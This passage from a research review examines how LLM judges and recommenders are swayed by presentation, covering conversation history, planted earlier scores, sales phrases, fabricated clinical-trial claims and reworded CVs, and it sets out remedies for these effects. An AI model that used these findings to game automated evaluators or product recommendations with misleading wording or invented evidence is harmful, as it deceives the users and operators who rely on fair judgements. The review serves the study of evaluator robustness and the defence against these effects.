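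- An appendix lists five comments that Nano always rejected without a history and always accepted after mostly "no" verdicts. Their score is −1, and the accompanying text correctly describes this as a shift away from the history.

The five-point figure averages the three reported scores, so it combines changes in "no" with changes in "yes". When all three are put on the same scale, the average shift is almost nine points towards "yes". Since "yes" was the favourable verdict in all three fields, earlier judgements of any kind seem to have made the evaluators more lenient.

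Models gave "yes" verdicts about six points more often when the earlier verdicts in the conversation were mostly "no" than when they were mostly "yes". This is a contrast effect. A mediocre piece of code, for example, may look better after a run of dangerous ones. Temkit has released the individual responses, so other researchers can check the direction of the effect.

A contrast effect would also fit earlier work on search results. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) had models rate batches of documents for relevance. On one topic, GPT-4o's average rating was 1.86 after four highly relevant documents and 2.49 after four less relevant ones. Three other models showed the same pattern. On some topics, though, most models showed no clear difference or moved towards the earlier ratings. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (Chen, Fang and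 colleagues, 2025) found that the influence of earlier judgements also varied with the personality the prompt assigned to the model.

Whether a mostly negative history affects verdicts more than a mostly positive one depends on the baseline. Temkit found that, compared with no history, mostly "no" histories changed verdicts on the same items 1.52 times as much as mostly "yes" ones, ignoring direction. Compared with a balanced history, the averages suggest the reverse, because mostly "yes" histories lowered acceptance by about five points and mostly "no" histories raised it by about one.

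Conversation history affects borderline submissions most, as attached cues do. The standardised effect was −0.36 for items on which a model's verdicts were most divided without a history, and −0.15 for items on which they were unanimous. The most common verdict changed in 15.3% of conditions across all items, in 29% for code and in 6% for meals.

**Length of the history.** The average effect didn't grow as the number of earlier judgements rose from 5 to 50, and Temkit didn't test fewer than 5. Llama 3.2 3B was an exception in a separate test of first-token probabilities, where its probability of "yes" rose by a further 13 points between 5 and 50 mostly "yes" judgements.

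Temkit also put five "no"-leaning judgements at the start, at the end or throughout a balanced history of 50. The average scores were between −0.36 and −0.39 in all three cases, and the paper concludes that any five are enough to shift the scores. But a balanced history without them had already produced −0.30 in one of the two models and −0.45 in the other, so the five may have had no effect.

In a more informative control, Temkit replaced the 50 earlier judgements with 50 irrelevant factual questions, such as one about the capital of France, and their answers, then repeated the test on code.

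| Model | Fall in "no" after 50 balanced judgements | Fall in "no" after 50 factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 30 points | 5 points (not significant) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45 points | 18 points |

Most of the leniency came from earlier judging rather than from the length of the conversation. Still, harmless trivia changed the smaller model's verdicts by 18 points. A tester who compared an essay preceded by a cheerful message with the same essay preceded by no message could mistake this kind of effect for priming.

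Temkit's software couldn't read 7.1% of the responses as "yes" or "no". If all of these had counted against the reported effect, its standardised size would shrink from −0.17 to −0.025, close to zero. If they had all supported it, the size would grow to −0.32. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range shows how uncertain the size is. The range covers only the combined average, not the effect of each kind of history.

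### Earlier scores as anchors

An earlier score can also stay in the conversation, for example when an evaluator sees a revised answer along with the previous version's score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested this with eight evaluators and 20 texts, scored from 0 to 5. The evaluators saw a note that called the text a revision and gave its previous score. This score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, but the evaluators had no way of knowing it was random.

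Seven of the eight evaluators gave lower scores than they did without a note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B's average fell by only 0.03 points, and its acceptance rate hardly changed.

A score like this is an *anchor* rather than a prime. A prime makes related words or ideas easier to bring to mind, while an anchor is a value on the same scale as the answer, which the judge may start from and adjust too little. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic demonstration, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The typical estimates were 25% and 45%, respectively. An earlier score that seems to come from a competent judge is also a reason to change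 one's mind, unlike the word "excellent" in a message about a holiday.

If the evaluators were anchoring on the number, a previous score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than a previous score of 3.9. The evidence is mixed. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no note, 4.80 with only the revision note and 4.36 with the previous score added, but the size of the previous score made almost no difference. On one summary, the model's new score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the previous score, which would make a difference of nearly 0.8 points between previous scores of 1.0 and 3.9.

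Every previous score was a fail, so the creative-writing result looks more like a reaction to negative information than like anchoring, and it doesn't show whether a high previous score would help a text. The note also included an attempt number, so the previous score may not explain the whole drop.

A verdict given in words can have a similar effect. The same researchers showed GPT-4.1 incorrect labels for business messages that it had to classify as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. It had classified 167 of the messages correctly without a label, and it switched to the incorrect label for 17 of these (10%).

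### Favourable meaning or word association

Suppose a test found that "excellent" in an earlier message raised an essay's score. The evaluator might be responding to the favourable attitude, or the word might simply make high marks more probable because the two often occur together in its training data. If the second explanation is right, "excellent" should raise the score even in a sentence saying that nothing was excellent.

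Kim and Choi (2026) compared attitude with association in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. They told a small language model that it loved a particular animal, then used it to score lists of invented words or numbers written by another model. The score was the probability that the judging model assigned to the list, so it measured how expected the list was rather than how good it was.

The animal affected the scores even though the lists never named it. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their own animal's name more than judges with a different animal did. When the lists contained numbers, judges preferred larger or smaller values depending on their animal, but this preference was unrelated to the animal's real size.

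Kim and Choi then changed "love" to "hate". The judges largely kept their number preferences, which should have reversed if the attitude mattered most. In another control, Kim and Choi mentioned both animals in every prompt and swapped only the attitudes, for example from liking sloths and disliking lemurs to the reverse. The difference between the judges' scores fell to a fifth or less of its original size. Most of the effect therefore came from mentioning the animal, whatever the stated attitude towards it.

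This is a reason not to assume that favourable meaning causes every shift, but it doesn't settle what happens in ordinary evaluation, because meaningless lists have no quality to assess and the models were very small. Meaning clearly does matter when a phrase describes the text being judged. Xu and colleagues tested seven kinds of cue, and for every kind the favourable version led to higher scores than the unfavourable one. Temkit tried to separate the effect of the word "no" from the effect of the idea of rejection by asking whether code should be rejected instead of whether it was ready, but 21 items were too few to distinguish the two.

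A direct test could use Kim and Choi's reversal. Each new conversation would begin with one of four short messages about a holiday, matched for length, followed by the same essay. The table shows the score each explanation predicts, relative to the neutral message.

| Earlier message | If favourable meaning matters | If word association matters |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel was near the station | Baseline | Baseline |
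| The hotel was truly excellent | Higher | Higher |
| The hotel was anything but excellent | Lower | Higher |
| The hotel was truly terrible | Lower | Lower |

The third message distinguishes between the explanations because it uses a favourable word to express an unfavourable opinion. The tester would need several versions of each message so that the result didn't depend on the word "excellent" alone.

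## Sales phrases and product recommendations

A model that recommends one of two products gives no score, so a tester can only count how often it chooses each one. If two cue phrases each make a product win every time, the tester can't tell from the counts which phrase is stronger. Buecheler and colleagues get around this by raising the price of the product with the phrase until the model stops preferring it.

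### Measuring a phrase as a price

The experiment uses product cards written in pairs, six pairs for headphones and six for coffee machines. The two products in a pair have the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. In each trial, the model sees two product cards, one with an extra sentence at the end of its description, and answers "Left" or "Right". Each product has the extra sentence in half of its trials, and the card with the extra sentence comes first in half of all trials.

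The researchers repeat the test with that product costing 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 26% more than the other. The sentence's *price-equivalent* is the smallest extra cost at which the model chooses the product no more than half the time:

PE = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

Here g is the extra cost as a percentage, and S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the sentence.

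The share rarely hits exactly half at one of the tested prices, so the researchers draw a straight line between the prices on either side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model chooses the product 74% of the time at 8% extra and 42% of the time at 12% extra. The share has to fall by 24 of those 32 points to reach 50%, so the crossing is three-quarters of the way from 8% to 12%:

8 + (74 − 50)/(74 − 42) × 4 = 11

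The sentence is then worth 11% of the price, or $11 on a $100 pair of headphones. If the model still chooses the product more than half the time when it is priced 26% higher, the test shows only that the sentence is worth more than 26%. If the model chooses the product less than half the time at equal prices, the sentence has made the model less likely to choose it and is worth zero or less.

### Why winning at equal price means little

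The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the model that Buecheler and colleagues tested most fully. Each row compares a card containing the listed sentence with a card that had no extra sentence, except in the last row, where the other card included "1 out of 10 buyers returns it".

| Sentence | Chosen at equal price (headphones) | Price-equivalent (headphones) | Price-equivalent (coffee machines) |
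|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." (or "coffee experts") | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
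| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 72% | 22.3% | Over 26% |

For headphones, six conditions won at least 95% of trials at equal price, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Five of these conditions are in the table, and the sixth compared the 10,000-customer sentence with a neutral sentence of similar length.

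Headphones with an added sentence mentioning a serial number were chosen in 99% of trials, although a serial number is no reason to buy them. The two products were otherwise so alike that almost any addition could break the tie. A small price difference also breaks it. When one of two identical products cost 2% more and neither had an added sentence, GPT-4o chose the more expensive one only 2% of the time. A tester who looked only at choices between equally priced products would have ranked the serial number alongside an expert's recommendation.

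The 10,000-customer claim carried a premium of 10.6% over a neutral sentence and 12.9% over no sentence, so most of its value came from its content. Between two neutral sentences, the premium was only 0.9%. GPT-4o gave the purely favourable phrases "A popular choice" and "A product that people love" (1.1% for headphones) no higher a premium than the serial number.

At equal price, the scarcity sentence won more often than the "keep" sentence, but it offset a much smaller price difference. This can happen because a phrase's price-equivalent is roughly its effect on the model's choice at equal price divided by the model's sensitivity to price. With no phrase, each extra percent of price lowered the log-odds of GPT-4o choosing a product by about 1.1. With the "keep" and "returns" sentences, it lowered them by only about 0.1. A 73% preference at equal price is a log-odds of 1, so it would be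 worth about 0.9% of the price at the higher sensitivity and 10% at the lower one. The "keep" and "returns" sentences apparently made GPT-4o less sensitive to price, as well as making it favour one product.

### Added claims and reworded facts

The best-seller, expert and scarcity sentences all add a claim, which may justify some preference. GPT-4o did respond to the content of the claims. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, compared with 21.6% for coffee experts. Even so, the 19.8% premium on $130 headphones is about $26, a lot for an unnamed expert quoted by the seller. The experiment can't show how much of that premium is an error.

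Three other comparisons kept the facts the same and changed only the wording. GPT-4o paid nothing extra for "25% of shoppers" over "1 in 4 shoppers", or for a rating of 4.8 out of 5 over 9.6 out of 10, but neither version in these pairs is more favourable. The third comparison, "keep" against "returns", is the only one that tests favourable wording of the same fact, and it had the largest price-equivalent of all.

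That result is the study's best evidence that wording alone has an effect, but it comes from one pair of sentences. Buecheler and colleagues didn't test either sentence against a card with neither, so the premium might come from models avoiding "returns" rather than favouring "keep". That would fit the tests of attached labels, where unfavourable cues usually had larger effects than favourable ones.

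In a further test, a language model wrote twelve truthful versions of one product description, all including the same best-seller and scarcity claims. The price-equivalent ranged from 2.3% to 8.0% across these versions. This is further evidence that wording matters when the facts stay fixed, but the test covered only one pair of products and doesn't show that the more favourable versions did better.

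### Differences between models

| Model | 10,000 customers | Experts | Scarcity | Serial number | "Keep" against "returns" | Being listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% or less | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 1.9% |
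| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Nova Micro | Over 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.4% | Over 110% | Over 80% |
| Jev | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The large effect of "keep" versus "returns" was absent in Llama 3.3 70B and in Jev, the decision model. Scarcity backfired with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the product with few left in stock only 19% of the time when prices were equal.

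Comparing models by price-equivalent can mislead, because some hardly respond to price. Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time whether it cost 10% or 80% more, so its very large price-equivalents don't mean that the phrases were unusually persuasive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a small price-equivalent for the opposite reason. It chose the expert-recommended product 75% of the time at equal price, but it is so sensitive to price that a 1.6% premium cancelled the preference.

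All of these figures are rough. For GPT-4o, the value of the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10% to over 26% across the six headphone pairs, and the average varied from 10.2% to 17.7% depending on the wording of the request for a recommendation. For Jev, sending the same cards in a structured format instead of as ordinary text raised the average from 2.0% to 10.8%.

Product order also affects the choice. GPT-4o chose the first product in 56% of trials, and an expert's recommendation was worth 25.7% of the price to it on the first card but 13.1% on the second. Showing each order equally often stops position from favouring one phrase, but the average can then hide how the model chooses. The small Llama 3.1 8B picked the first product about 97% of the time, yet over balanced trials each product's share would be near 50%, the same as if the model had chosen at random.

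### Brand names and invented evidence

Brand names can also affect which product a model recommends when thes​pecifications are the same. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three models lists of ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. But when an invented brand had better specifications in a two-product comparison, the models chose the real brand only about 3% of the time. A familiar name may be evidence of reliability, so the preference isn't clearly a mistake.

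Chu and Hou then added sales language to the invented brand's description but kept the specifications equal. Without the sales language, the invented brand won about 4% of comparisons. The table shows how often it won with moderately strong sales language.

| Type of language | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, such as a clinical trial | 55% | 69% | 99% |
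| Social proof, such as users' testimonials | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| Scarcity | 0% | 32% | 1% |

As in the headphone tests, claims that resembled evidence worked much better than sales pressure, but stronger language didn't always work better. As the authority claims went from mildest to most aggressive, the invented brand's share rose from 15% to 93% with GPT-4o mini, while with Claude it rose from 14% to 55% and then fell to 9%. Adding social proof to the moderate authority claim also reduced the brand's share with Claude, to 21%.

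The authority claims were fabricated, and some included a trial's size and statistical result. The findings therefore measure how easily false evidence persuades a model, and provide little evidence about the effect of favourable wording alone.

Chu and Hou estimate that authority language had the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars or a 15.3% discount. The rating estimate is less reliable than a price-equivalent because the language and the better rating never competed in the same trial. The researchers instead found the rating advantage that had produced the same average win rate, 73%, in another experiment. No rating advantage they tested won more than 77% of the time, so a slightly more effective phrase would have had no equivalent. For Claude, authority language won 55% of comparisons, but the win rate for rating advantages levelled off at about 43%.

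The benefit also depends on what competitors write. In the lists of ten, when one invented brand used authority language, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. When all nine invented brands did, the real brand's share was 94%. A test that puts a phrase on only one product can therefore overstate how much the phrase helps in a shop where every seller uses similar phrases.

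### Phrases attached to a weaker option

A choice is easier to call an error when one option is better. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models chose from sets of typically five products or job candidates. The best option met every requirement, and each of the others missed one. The researchers attached a phrase to one of the weaker options and measured the change in how often the models chose the best one. They used 200 items for shopping and 200 for recruitment.

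| Phrase on a weaker option | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: high recent sales | −24.0 points | −28.5 | −19.5 | −18.5 |
| Shopping: flash sale or little stock | −2.5 | +0.5 | −18.0 | +0.5 |
| Shopping: irrelevant sentence | +5.0 | −3.5 | +7.0 | −1.5 |
| Recruitment: recommended by a chief executive | −20.5 | −42.0 | −8.5 | −5.5 |
| Recruitment: has a competing offer | +6.5 | +7.0 | +4.0 | +8.0 |
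| Recruitment: irrelevant sentence | −19.5 | −9.0 | −10.5 | −29.0 |

In shopping tasks, adding a claim of high sales made all four models miss the best product much more often. Adding an irrelevant sentence did little harm, so the effect came from the claim and not just from the extra text.

The recruitment results are much less clear. An irrelevant sentence lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o about as much as a chief executive's recommendation did, and it lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy far more than the recommendation did. Only Gemini 3 Pro seems to have responded mainly to the recommendation. That result is also uncertain, because the model's accuracy without an added phrase varied from 57% to 91% between recruitment tests.

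Tang and colleagues also rewrote weaker candidates' CVs to include a prestigious university or a senior job at Google. That changes the candidates' qualifications, so a model that then preferred them may have been right.

Phrases mattered most when the candidates were close. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, a recommendation lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5% when the weaker candidates missed one of three requirements. When they missed two, accuracy was about 99% with or without the recommendation.

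### CVs with the same qualifications

Several researchers have varied the presentation of a CV while trying to keep the qualifications fixed. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and produced five versions of each CV, including a wordier one, one in more polished prose and one with layout errors. Of the 510 versions, 505 passed automatic checks on the facts. Six small open models scored every CV separately. Changing the presentation altered the result of 28.5% to 45.6% of 1,000 comparisons between two candidates, depending on the model.

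Both CVs in each comparison were changed to the same style, so these figures don't show that polished wording helps an applicant. The study also doesn't measure how much the results vary when the same CV is scored repeatedly. A change from a tie to a narrow win counts as an altered decision, and a fifth of the original pairs were equally qualified, so some of the changes were probably trivial.

Larger models may be less swayed by wording when they can declare a tie. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) duplicated CVs, reworded them without changing the qualifications and added different signals of race or gender. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 declined to choose between equally qualified candidates 98% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 95% and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. GPT-5's figure fell to 84% for nursing jobs. The smaller model's choices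 can't be attributed to wording, because the demographic signals also differed. The ties are more informative, since they mean that neither difference decided the outcome, although the rewording wasn't meant to be favourable.

Applicants can gain a large advantage by having a language model rewrite their CV summary. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models rewrite only the summaries of 2,245 human-written CVs. They report that, after controlling for content quality, the models' bias towards their own versions over the human ones ranged from 67% to 82%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs.

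The researchers attribute this to models recognising their own writing. However, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B didn't consistently prefer their own versions to other models' versions, so they may instead favour the polished style that many models share. Either way, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of favourable wording from that of the style's other features.

Even two favourable descriptions can have different effects. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested 300 CVs with the same work history, education and skills. They added words stereotypically associated with men, such as "decisive" and "technical lead", or with women, such as "empathetic" and "people manager". The male-associated words led to higher salary estimates in all eight combinations of four models and two recruiter roles. This isn't purely an effect of tone, because a technical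 lead and a people manager do different work.

The closest match to the research-paper experiment uses interview answers instead of CVs. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote hedged and unhedged answers to 100 interview questions and had seven models score them on a five-point rubric. The unhedged answers averaged 3.28 and the hedged ones 2.61, which is about 20% lower, not the 25.6% given in the abstract.

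The researchers tried to choose hedges that wouldn't suggest a lack of knowledge, but phrases such as "I think" and "it seems" can still suggest it when candidates describe their own expertise. They also worry that the penalty would fall more heavily on women, who hedge more in interviews. In the study they cite, women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. The heavily hedged and unhedged answers differ by much more than that, so we can't infer from their scores how much an average woman would lose.

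## Reducing the effect without discarding information

A good remedy stops favourable wording from affecting the score while keeping the information that should affect it. The easiest remedies change what surrounds the text or how the tester asks the question. Rewriting the text or retraining the evaluator can correct for wording that those remedies miss, but both can also make the evaluator's judgement worse.

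### Removing labels and revision claims

Before sending a text to an evaluator, a tester can delete filenames, authors' names, revision notes, earlier scores and claims such as "professionally refined". *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites work by Christian and Mazor that distinguishes telling a model to ignore information from withholding it. Only withholding a label ensures that it has no effect.

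*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* shows that hiding an earlier label can affect how often a model corrects errors. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 business messages that a classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when the wrong label was hidden and 11.3% when it was shown.

Every label in that test was wrong, so the test couldn't show what a tester loses by hiding correct ones. Over all 441 messages, the earlier classifier's real labels were about as accurate (49.7%) as GPT-4.1 working without labels (about 48.8%), and combining the two might have worked better than either alone. Software can combine them after the evaluator has given its own verdict, so that the label can't influence it.

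The same goes for facts that the evaluator can't check. A verified sales figure should be kept and presented in the same plain format for every product, but "a popular choice" can be deleted. Deleting fields that software added takes almost no effort. Praise inside the text is harder to remove, because a person or a model has to decide which sentences to cut.

### Judging each item in a fresh conversation

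In Temkit's tests, a history of other judgements raised "yes" verdicts by about nine points on average. A fresh conversation removes earlier messages, verdicts and scores, so new verdicts no longer depend on which items came first, though they aren't necessarily more accurate.

Scoring each essay in a separate prompt means the evaluator has to process the rubric every time, so a 600-token rubric adds 600,000 tokens over 1,000 essays. The evaluator also can't compare one essay with the rest. To give it something to compare each essay with, a tester can put the same few marked examples in every prompt. The examples may make the evaluator more lenient or strict overall, so the pass mark needs checking, but they are the same for every author.

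### Asking the question both ways

A tester can address the effect of a question's own wording by also asking the opposite question. For example, the tester could ask an evaluator several times whether each of three essays is acceptable, and several times whether it is unacceptable, using the same standard in both prompts.

| Essay | "Yes" to acceptable | "No" to unacceptable | Average support | Decision |
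|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 85% | Accept |
| B | 70% | 20% | 45% | Refer |
| C | 20% | 10% | 15% | Reject |

As in Huang's analysis of yes/no answers, averaging the two cancels any lean towards "yes", which is 5 points for essay A.

Essay B passes on one question and fails on the other. The wording alone changes its support by 50 points, so rejecting it because its average is just below half would be a mistake. The tester should treat it as undecided and check specific facts or ask a person. In safety screening, where a wrong acceptance does much more harm than a wrong rejection, the tester may reasonably count conflicting results as failures if they adopt that rule beforehand.

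Asking both ways doubles the number of calls, and people have to resolve the conflicting answers. In the earlier test of opposite questions, GPT-5-mini contradicted itself on about 6% of pairs, but the smallest Llama model did so on two-thirds, which would leave most pairs for people to decide. The average is also wrong if the wording doesn't shift both answers equally, for example because a small model misreads "unacceptable". Asking both ways also doesn't correct for favourable wording inside an essay, which can help the essay on both questions.

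*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) is a prompting method that needs no training. The model answers the question, rewrites it with the opposite framing, writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and then revises its first answer. This takes four calls per question.

Lim and colleagues tested eight open models on questions about social stereotypes. On one benchmark, the difference in bias between positive and negative wording fell by 92% on average. But these questions were deliberately written without the information needed to answer them, so "unknown" was always correct. A method that made a model answer "unknown" to every question would also have removed the difference.

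It is also unclear how much considering the opposite wording helps. For one Llama model, the gap on questions about disability was 12.3 points at first, 3.4 after revision with a guideline, and 0.2 once the model also considered the opposite wording. On questions about gender, that last step reduced the gap only from 2.8 points to 2.5. DeFrame has not been tested on scoring essays or papers.

### Scoring against specific checks of fact

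A question such as "How strong is the evidence?" leaves room for tone to influence the answer. For the report on the water filter, a tester could replace it with narrower questions:

1. How many trials does the report describe?
2. What share of the lead did the filter remove?
3. Did any trial take place in an ordinary kitchen?
4. Does the conclusion claim more than the trials support?

Software then turns the answers into a score. Replacing "may" with "clearly" should affect only the fourth answer.

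Dividing a rubric into criteria isn't enough by itself. In the experiment with 504 research papers, all six models gave confidently worded versions higher marks for evidence even though the results were the same. Deciding whether evidence is "convincing" still calls for an overall impression, whereas a person can look up the number of trials. Asking about facts that can be looked up addresses tone, praise and persuasion within the text, but the case for it is only an argument, so each tester needs to check it.

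Someone has to write the checks for each kind of text, and a fixed list can miss merits that nobody anticipated, such as an original method. A separate score with limited weight can cover such merits.

### Averaging over neutral paraphrases

Averaging repeated runs of the same prompt doesn't remove a wording shift. A score can be written as

score = q + b + e

where q is the score the text deserves, b is the shift caused by the wording and e is run-to-run noise. The noise differs between runs and averages out, but b is the same every time. If b is 0.4 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging 25 runs reduces the typical noise to 0.1. The expected score is still 0.4 points too high, and the tester now has more confidence in it.

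Each wording has its own value of b, so averaging scores across wordings removes the shift only if those values cancel out. If three neutral versions of a question shift the score by +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, their average has no shift. But if three paraphrases of a boastful essay all stay boastful, with shifts of +0.5, +0.4 and +0.3, the average is still 0.4 points too high. Asking for several estimates doesn't uniformly remove bias either, according to the title of *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*.

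The safest approach is to paraphrase the question and use the same set of wordings for every text. Five wordings require five times as many calls as one. Paraphrasing the text being judged takes more work and may change what it claims.

### Telling the evaluator to ignore wording or reason first

Adding a warning to the prompt has mostly produced poor results, though it is an easy first step because it takes only a sentence or two.

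In the maths-persuasion study, Hwang and colleagues told the evaluator to ignore attempts to persuade it and to grade only the solution's quality. This reduced the effects of appeals to consistency and pity but not those of appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking the evaluator to reason before grading tended to increase the effects, because the persuasive language appeared in its justification. The test used one Qwen model and one benchmark, where the original effects were only 0.1% to 1.8% of the score, so it is too limited to establish how well either instruction works.

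*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested both approaches on a larger effect. GPT-4.1 gave the same summary a score out of 5, with and without a note giving a low previous score. For each instruction, the researchers made 100 calls without the note and 400 with it.

| Added instruction | Score without note | Score with note | Shift | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | – |
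| Analyse each criterion before scoring | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 18% |
| Disregard earlier scores and revision notes | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | 6% |

The warning raised the score with the note from 3.82 to 4.04, just above the pass mark of 4, but it raised the score without the note by slightly more, so the disadvantage remained. A tester who looked only at the version with the note would wrongly conclude that the warning had worked.

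The warning helped GPT-4.1 classify business messages when it saw a wrong label. Without the warning, a wrong label reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With it, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the model saw the label, although the label's true effect could be about 5 points in either direction. Having the model reason first did not clearly protect against the label, and it lowered accuracy to 68.0% even when there was no label.

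By contrast, a warning did not reduce the framing effect in *Cognitive Mirrors*, an October 2026 paper by Zaynab Shahid. According to Everything-PR's *AI Bias Warnings* (2026), Shahid added a preamble that named and defined the bias and told the model to resist it. Gain wording raised "yes" answers by 53 points without the preamble and 54 with it. The analysis covered three open models and only ten scenarios for each bias, but an effective warning should have noticeably reduced a gap that large.

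In *Framing Matters*, Hwang and colleagues found that instructing models to judge objectively made their decisions change more often with the wording. For three small models, the share of decisions that changed rose from 22–32% to 51–53%. Choosing at random between two options would also change the decision about half the time, so the instruction may have made the models' choices more random rather than more sensitive to framing.

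More reasoning doesn't reliably help. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) gave seven models increasing budgets for reasoning and found no reliable change in any of six biases, but it used only five items per bias, so it could have missed modest changes. Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models were among the evaluators least affected by misleading cues. But Kimi K2, which answered without a separate reasoning stage, lost 12.4% of its correct choices to such cues, almost the same as the reasoning model o4-mini (12.3%). The reasoning models' advantage may therefore come more from general ability than from reasoning.

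### Training with matched pairs

Training can target wording that a tester can't delete. The evaluator should learn to score two answers equally when they differ only in wording, and to prefer the better one when they differ only in substance. Training only on pairs that differ in wording could produce an evaluator that gives every answer the same score.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, apply this principle in a method called Crome. If Δ is the difference between the scores of two answers and σ is the function that turns it into a probability, the penalties during training are:

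- **Pairs with a better answer:** −ln σ(Δ), where Δ is the better answer's score minus the other's
- **Tied pairs:** −½[ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

Both penalties are 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores. A two-point gap lowers the first penalty to 0.13 if the better answer is ahead, but raises the second to 1.13 if the answers are equally good.

A language model makes the pairs that differ in substance by improving or worsening one quality of an answer, such as its accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues make the main tied pairs by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so both deserve the same score. They prefer this to paraphrasing because a paraphrase can accidentally change the content.

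A Gemma model trained with Crome chose the better answer in 87.8% of cases on a standard benchmark, compared with 81.2% after ordinary training. It also outperformed competing methods on 21 of 23 kinds of altered text, including paraphrases and added irrelevant text. But Crome improved overall accuracy more than it reduced sensitivity to presentation. Accuracy still fell by 19.8% from the original texts to the altered ones, only slightly less than the 21.5% for RRM, an earlier method.

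The researchers also made tied pairs that come closer to isolating wording, by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its original style. Training on these pairs gave the best results on the altered texts, while training on the unrelated-question pairs gave the best results on the standard benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues trained evaluators on wrong answers written to look attractive, for instance by sounding assertive or citing authorities. GPT-4o wrote these answers and checked whether the correct answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% that failed this check. During training, the evaluator chose between answers and received a reward for each correct choice. The table gives the results for a Qwen model.

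| Training | Correct choices lost to a cue | Accuracy on plain pairs | Accuracy on pairs with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Ordinary | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| With attractive wrong answers | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |

In the last row, the evaluator was more accurate after the special training with the misleading cues than without them. The stylistic cues always favoured the worse answer, in training and in the test, so the evaluator may have learned that confident or attractive answers are usually wrong. That would be a new bias against good answers that sound confident. To check for this bias, a tester would have to add the cues to the better answer as well.

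The special training also lowered scores on four general benchmarks by 0.7 to 3.7 points compared with ordinary training. Using a larger share of attractive wrong answers did not increase protection and lowered general performance further.

A more direct intervention changes the model's internal calculations. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang and colleagues estimated the directions in which a model's hidden state moved when a description became more vivid or emphasised a different time horizon, then removed the state's components along those directions. If the direction were (1, 0), a state of (3, 2) would become (0, 2). They also steered the model towards a direction derived from its description of its own values, and added a prompt about relying on those values.

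Together, these changes cut the share of decisions that flipped from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen. But some of the reworded dilemmas had lost relevant facts, so part of the improvement could come from the models ignoring those facts. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

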